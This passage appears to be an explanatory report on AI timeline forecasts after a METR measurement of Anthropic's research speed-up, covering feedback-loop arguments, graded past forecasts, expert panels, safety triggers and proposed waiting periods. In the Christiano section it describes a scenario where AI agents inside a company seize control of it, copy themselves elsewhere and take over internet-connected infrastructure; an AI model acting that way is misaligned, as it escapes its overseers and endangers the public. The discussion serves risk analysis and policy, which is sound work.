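Some of these trends are steep. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that the share of research work that Anthropic's AI "leads" rose from under 1% in February to more than 26% in August. But that is only six months of growth, so small differences in the curve used to extend it will change the forecast date a good deal. The last part of the work may also be the hardest to automate, as Narayanan argued in reply to the same figures.

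The February date comes from simulations that were unlikely under the model. When a measurement is this unlikely under a model, the error may lie in the model, in the measurement, or partly in both. Suppose a forecaster's earlier median for the multiplier was 1.2, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more, and the new estimate of 1.7 has a typical error of about 25%. Weighting the two by their precision gives a multiplier of about 1.4. The group suspects that its model needs changing, which would be a reason to trust the measurement more, but it couldn't reach a firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

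The forecasts for February and for mid-2028 are also not directly comparable, because the model includes further speed-up from automation, whereas the simple extrapolations mostly leave it out. When the forecasters required the simulations to match a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026 as well as November, the model's dates moved later, because AI's contribution grew faster than that in most of the simulations that matched November alone.

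### From AI research to everything else

The group gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such an AI could also do AI research, so it is unlikely to exist before a superhuman AI researcher does. Someone who gives a 75% chance that the AI researcher will arrive by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance that the broader AI will too, must think that if the first arrives in time, the second has a two-thirds chance of following before the year ends. Unless the AI researcher arrives by early 2027, this means a takeoff of a few months.

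METR's assessment contains no evidence about that interval. Tadepalli argues that the AI Futures Model treats the step as one more milestone in AI research, which is the assumption that people with longer timelines reject. He is undecided but finds a delay at this step plausible.

Patel argues for a short interval. He had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, but now expects it by 2030 and thinks it could come as early as 2027. He changed his mind because AI went from failing at four-digit addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. He thinks current systems are even better suited to AI research than to mathematics, because mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method works, which they can test by experiment.

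This is a good argument that AI research will be among the first fields that AI masters, but by the same reasoning, fields without quick, clear results should take longer. Patel expects automated researchers to make so much progress in a year that the other fields soon follow. His range of dates still allows about three years for this, which is much more cautious than a forecast for the end of 2027.

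### Davidson's three-part feedback loop

In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson, whose work on software feedback the forecasters also used, says that METR's findings strongly support earlier automation of AI research. AI is already better at research than he had realised, he says, and is improving faster. He distinguishes this from the idea that progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips, for which he sees only moderate support. The returns parameter r is meant to measure whether that acceleration would occur.

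He divides the feedback loop into three links:

| Link | How his view changed |
|---|---|
| Better AI provides more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More research labour increases total research effort | Stronger, but a shortage of compute could still hold it back |
| More research effort produces better AI | A little stronger |

Davidson argues that labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running into a shortage of compute. That would rule out the strongest version of the bottleneck argument, in which extra labour adds almost nothing to research effort unless compute grows too. It wouldn't rule out a later shortage, which he has always considered more plausible.

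Davidson's reasoning depends on only labour having sped up. If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute also grew faster than usual, Anthropic's progress is compatible with even a strong compute bottleneck, because the extra compute would have eased it. Data on Anthropic's experiment compute would therefore help show both how much AI contributed and how likely an explosion is.

METR reported no foreseeable bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica (2026) also considers this finding important in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Davidson counts it as some evidence against the worry that many new algorithms work only with ever larger training runs. But Anthropic redacted the details, and a year without a bottleneck wouldn't show that an explosion could continue.

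Davidson also points out that anyone who doubts AI's role in the speed-up needs another explanation for it. If better training methods caused it, each unit of research effort produced more progress than expected, and the last link in his table is stronger than it seemed. This is a fair point about the past year, but it applies less to the future if the gain came from the one-time discovery of an unusually good method, such as reinforcement learning.

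Davidson concludes that the evidence "still could go either way" on an explosion. The AI Futures Project lists among its methods a simple model of his that gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if software feedback is strong enough to accelerate by itself. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, and he thinks people couldn't cope with that either.

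### Christiano and other forecasters

Paul Christiano, who had long argued for a gradual takeoff, estimated a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The takeover estimate is lower partly because an AI that could overthrow a government might not try to. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

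The new forecast doesn't necessarily contradict his earlier views, since he had always allowed some chance of a sudden takeoff, and superintelligence that transformed the economy in 2027 would count as one by his own test. But he now puts much more probability on the next twelve months than most people who expected a gradual takeoff would have.

In Christiano's scenario, a large group of AI agents working inside a company gains control of it, copies itself elsewhere and takes over internet-connected infrastructure. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) says that Christiano considers this plausible within 6 to 12 months but stresses that the timing is highly uncertain. Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz,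 2026) reports that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

To get from METR's data to his forecast, Christiano has to assume that AI research will speed up a great deal more, that the resulting AI will be good at things other than research, and that it could beat human opposition. He has relevant experience from leading alignment research at OpenAI and AI safety at a US government institute. But the published evidence doesn't establish a probability as specific as one in three, and someone with similar knowledge could reasonably give a very different number.

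In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, though his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%. The two agreed that the need for a plan mattered more than their difference in probability.

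Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many people should have shortened their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid progress for some time. He also worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than one possibility. Tadepalli similarly thinks people are changing their minds too quickly.

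### How far each conclusion goes beyond the data

The November forecasts combine METR's measurement with very different amounts of further reasoning. The table starts with the conclusion closest to the published data.

| Conclusion | What it requires beyond the published scores |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving faster on benchmarks | Very little, though some ways of analysing the scores show almost no change |
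| AI caused most of the speed-up | Trust in METR's reading of redacted evidence, and experiment compute close to its old trend |
| Anthropic's researchers get about ten times as much done | A formula for how labour and experiments combine |
| A superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 | A fast pace that lasts, and a good estimate of how capable such an AI must be |
| Progress will then keep accelerating | Feedback strong enough to overcome harder research and a limited supply of chips |
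| AI may well beat top experts at nearly everything before 2028 | Rapid progress from AI research to other fields |
| AI may be able to overthrow a government within a year | The ability to act in the world against human resistance |

A reader can reject one row without rejecting every row below it. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 even if AI caused little of the recent speed-up. At 1.9 times the old rate, the 14 months from the start of November 2026 to the end of 2027 would bring as much progress as 27 months used to, whatever the cause. At 1.4 times, they would bring about 20 months' worth. The cause matters mainly for whether the faster pace will last and whether it will increase again.

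## How dated forecasts have fared and what they are used for

Many forecasts of AI progress have reached their target dates, and most of those about test scores and revenue were too low. It is too early to score the November forecasts for 2027.

### Forecasts that came due in 2025 and 2026

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, though anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

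| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

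Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, but even he hadn't expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. He gives two reasons for his early mistakes. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also paid too little attention to small gains in low scores. If a score grows by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% is as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

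Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one, with a computer-checked proof, in September 2026. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, which is about 4% a year if spread evenly. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

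One surprise doesn't prove that 7% was a bad forecast, because events with a 7% chance do sometimes happen. Forecasters therefore score many predictions together, often with the **Brier score**:

score = (probability given − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Todd's 7% forecast scores 0.86, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. If AI had solved nothing by the deadline, the 7% forecast would have scored 0.005. Over many questions, forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

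Todd also gave ranges for five formal forecasts. Three outcomes fell inside them, and in the other two, progress was much faster than he predicted. If these were 80% ranges, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time, so the misses are weak evidence about Todd's skill. The number of people who missed in the same direction is more informative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the same error on three earlier benchmarks. But the recent misses aren't independent, since one unexpectedly fast run of progress could have caused nearly all of them.

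Forecasters did better on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out too high. Forecasts are therefore not always too slow, although those for the benchmarks were.

Cotra's forecast for software engineering looked too low within weeks. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the best AI would have a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Reaching her median would then take only one more doubling in ten months, although horizons had recently been doubling about every four months. Opus 4.6 also solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some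 of the time. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

In January, Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research without humans by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right again. In October, METR found that AI still needed human help with the most important parts of training. This makes full automation by the end of the year very unlikely, so her forecast should score well.

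### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions for its own forecasters to grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of events in the scenario would take about 18 months. In July 2026 they added a note that newer data suggested about 75%.

Individual results varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best AI reached 74.5%, so the actual gain was less than a fifth of the predicted one. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

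The estimated pace also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category gave 58–66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90%, but by then they had removed some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Removing them may explain part of the apparent improvement.

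AI's effect on research was one of the measures progressing most slowly in August, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. By November, they read METR's assessment as putting the same effect five months ahead of the scenario. AI can't have improved enough in three months to explain the whole change. The effect is hard to measure, and it matters more to a takeoff than revenue or test scores do.

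### Medians that moved later, then earlier

In January 2026, newspapers reported that the *AI 2027* forecasters had pushed back their predictions. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that several of these articles exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. The table avoids this mistake by comparing medians for the same milestone, an AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks.

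| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) or August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In November 2026, the group's members gave this AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. A 65% chance implies a median in 2027, earlier than either forecaster's median when *AI 2027* came out.

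Median forecasts for the automated coder, an easier milestone, also moved earlier during 2026. Kokotajlo's went from late 2029 in January to mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then January 2030. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and by November the whole group expected it in 2027.

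The question also changed slightly. In August the forecasters agreed to assume that companies would go as fast as they technically could. Before that, they hadn't settled whether to allow for governments or companies slowing progress. A forecaster who had been allowing for delays would now give an earlier date without having learned anything new about AI.

### Responding to evidence or not knowing?

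Some of the changes came from new measurements. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's new task suite and newly tested AIs led them to shorten their estimates of the doubling time for time horizons. Kokotajlo's estimate fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's fell from 5.5 to 4.5.

Other changes came from revising the method. Lifland moved his median later in July 2025, partly because the group had corrected its model, and again in November because a new model gave later dates. In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. But Opus 4.6 was not an automated coder, so its performance couldn't establish what horizon an automated coder would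 need.

There is a rough test for overreaction. If forecasters use evidence well, the squares of the changes in their probability for an event should add up, on average, to this total by the time they learn the answer:

expected total = p × (1 − p)

Here p is the forecaster's first probability, so a first forecast of 45% gives a total of about 0.25. If the forecaster then moves to 20% and back up to 55%, the squared changes already add up to about 0.19, but the forecaster is still as unsure as at the start and will have to move again. Together, the past and future changes amount to more movement than good updating usually produces.

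A single case like this is weak evidence, since even an ideal forecaster sometimes gets misleading news and has to reverse. The AI Futures forecasters' medians also reversed, moving later for most of a year and then earlier. The forecasters were responding to evidence, but, as they had said, they didn't know how to turn it into a date. In August, Lifland's 80% range for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so a shift of two or three years in the median is small by comparison.

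The November surprise is harder to excuse as admitted uncertainty, because even Kokotajlo's version of the model had treated such a speed-up as very unlikely. Lifland had already been setting his forecasts later than the models' dates to allow for unknown mistakes, an adjustment that can be sensible and still move a forecast in the wrong direction. For a milestone similar to the automated coder, he had given 2030 when the 2025 model gave December 2028, and in August 2026 he thought his date looked better than the model's.

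### Panels that expect 2047 and 2050

Large panels give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey run from 20 April to 11 May. To count as AGI in the survey, a system had to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

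The panellists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed, and the year they expected this if it happened. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, and the year 2047.

If we treat the median answers as one person's forecast, the overall chance by 2050 is therefore 80% of 50%, or 40%. The chance reaches 50% in about 2057, rather than 2050, if it rises evenly between 2050 and 2065.

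The panel's milestone requires beating a 90th-percentile professional, which is easier than beating the top experts, as Lifland and Kokotajlo's requires. That should make the panel's date earlier, but its requirements for price, public sale and agreement among the panellists should make it later. The panel also didn't assume that companies would go as fast as they could, and it answered six months before METR's assessment. These differences explain part of the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain twenty years.

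AI nearly reached the panel's short-term forecast while the survey was still open. Experts expected the best 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had a horizon of 3.1 hours. The experts also gave even odds that an AI would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.1 to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings, or less than ten months even at METR's old rate of one doubling every seven months.

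This is a good reason to doubt the panel's view of software progress, but a weaker reason to doubt the 2050 date, because a panellist could badly underestimate progress in programming and still be right that the last few occupations will take decades.

### A good record before takeoff

Kokotajlo uses the grading of *AI 2027* to forecast. If events move at 75% of the story's speed, the automated coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. Adjusting dates this way is reasonable for milestones that depend mostly on existing trends. Applying the same percentage to the story's takeoff is much riskier, because no one has observed a takeoff.

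Suppose two forecasters agree about chips, revenue and time horizons up to the point when AI can do nearly all AI research. One expects software progress to accelerate after that, and the other expects it to soon fade. Their forecasts for 2025 and 2026 are almost identical, so if those forecasts come true, anyone who gave the two views even odds beforehand should still do so. The two views differ on the returns parameter r, which had very little effect on benchmark scores while people did most of the research.

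Speed-ups of the kind METR measured in November are more useful, because the two theories start to predict different things once AI does much of the work. But an initial speed-up also fits the theory that feedback soon fades. To tell the two apart, researchers need to see whether progress keeps accelerating when computing power isn't growing any faster.

A forecaster's record on ordinary questions might not carry over to other kinds either. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, but says researchers need to learn how much this success declines on other kinds of question. Human superforecasters, for example, had the best record in geopolitics but were among the worst at predicting AI.

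Forecasts are easier to check when they include predictions about what should happen along the way. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic's prediction only about a 6% chance of coming true. It credits the company with making a prediction at all, but says more precise predictions about earlier stages would have been better. These wouldn't test the takeoff itself, but they could show that a forecast was going wrong before its date arrived.

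### Acting on a date or a distribution

A planner who acts on a single date usually has to treat it as a deadline. Suppose a government needs two years to set up an inspection agency and aims to finish by the median arrival date. If the median is right, the agency has an even chance of being late. The forecast also gives a 50% chance that the date will pass without an arrival, but if that happens, people may conclude that the danger was imaginary.

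A probability distribution lets a planner compare the cost of acting early with the cost of acting late. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would prevent a $1 billion loss if the automated coder arrived that year. It is worth buying in any year when the chance of arrival is above 1%. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of arrival by June 2027, so the safeguard was worth buying then, even though his median was 2030.

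Distributions can also make disagreements less important. In August, the three AI Futures forecasters' medians for the automated coder were more than two years apart, and the dates by which they gave a 90% chance were forty years apart. But all three gave a 10% chance by dates between January and June 2027 (Lifland and colleagues chart the full ranges). Anyone who wanted to be ready before the chance reached 10% would have had almost the same deadline whichever forecaster they believed.

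Even the panel's much later forecast could justify the $10 million, if the loss came with AGI as the panel defines it instead. The forecast implies about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, or an average of 1.5% a year. But most of that chance probably falls in the later years, so a planner who trusted the panel might wait.

This approach relies on the tails of the distribution, where forecasters have the least evidence. A planner can allow for this by checking whether the decision would change if the probability were three times higher or lower, which it would not for Lifland's 10%.

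### Acting on a measured trigger

A **trigger** is a measured value at which someone has agreed in advance to act. For example, officials might evacuate a town when a river reaches a marked level. They need a gauge they can trust and enough time to get people out, but they don't have to predict the date of the flood.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold of this kind. Anthropic (2026) clarified its definition in April, after readers pointed out that the wording could be clearer. According to Cotra, the July version has two conditions:

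1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's assessment shows that the company had already crossed it. METR's range for the speed-up extends both below and above 2, so it is unclear from the measurement whether progress has fully doubled. The trigger also still involves forecasting, because the word "expects" means that Anthropic could meet the first condition based on a forecast.

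A trigger matters only if it leads to action. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's policy required the company to stop training an AI that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. Anthropic replaced this with more flexible responses, and an executive said unilateral promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, so the old commitment was less binding than it seemed.

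Flexibility is useful when the measurement is this uncertain, since a strict rule could halt a company's work because of noise in its benchmarks. But flexibility also leaves the company to decide what crossing the threshold means at the point when it has the most to lose by stopping.

### Slowing down without a date

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the explanation quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted better security for its models and better alignment, meaning AI that reliably behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

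In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks that is slightly too low. The two descriptions are compatible because a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead while its researchers keep improving the methods that the later training run will use.

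Amodei also proposed a law under which companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. The forecasters estimated what these waits would do if they applied throughout a takeoff:

| Waiting period | Delay to superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that beats top experts |
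|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period has more effect than postponing one training run because it delays each new model's contribution to research. The later milestone moves further because the wait has slowed more rounds of improvement by then. The estimates for 60–90 days generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small model improvement. If it covered only major releases, a company might avoid much of the delay.

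These figures come from the same kind of model that failed to predict November's evidence. They may still be more reliable than the dates it forecasts, because each figure compares two simulations that share most of their errors. But the size of the delay depends on the strength of the feedback, which nobody has tested.

A waiting period also doesn't require anyone to know when takeoff will start. It lengthens the time between one model and the next whether the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027 or 2040. If it arrives in 2040, the main drawback is slower progress until then.

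Amodei and the forecasters disagree about how much slowing is enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. He would also rather limit the computing power companies can use for AI research than block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. A limit on computing power works even if nobody notices that an AI has passed the threshold.

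### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that people shouldn't expect a clear signal before AGI arrives. He began with an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke drift into a waiting room. Three-quarters of people waiting alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when they sat with two actors who ignored it.

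Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish. He expected no equivalent for AGI. Experts would keep disagreeing about whether it was near, and each impressive new system would seem less impressive once people understood how it worked. He also described a panel of prominent researchers who were confident that AGI was far away but at first fell silent when he asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years.

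Cotra reached a similar point in February 2026. She still thought full automation of AI research that year was unlikely, but for the first time she knew of no solid trend she could extrapolate to rule it out.

The best reply to Yudkowsky is that people can build an alarm. If companies and governments agree on a measurement and a response beforehand, nobody has to risk looking foolish by acting first. METR's assessment had some of this effect, since several forecasters changed their dates within days of its publication. But when a measurement landed close to Anthropic's threshold, the result was more an ambiguous sign than an alarm. The company and Cotra described it differently, and outsiders couldn't check either description because Anthropic had redacted the most informative evidence.

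To work, a trigger would need a public measurement by someone outside the company and a response the company couldn't easily renegotiate. It would also need takeoff to be gradual. If AI is nearly useless for research until shortly before it becomes dangerous, a threshold based on faster research would give almost no warning.

Even in a gradual takeoff, measuring progress might take too long. METR published its assessment 12 weeks after it began work at Anthropic. If the pace of progress doubled after each advance that used to take a year, so that ten years' worth of progress took 12 months, a 12-week assessment would use up nearly a quarter of that time. Amodei wants the law to require independent evaluators inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. If they measured progress continuously, a trigger could lead to action within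 days.
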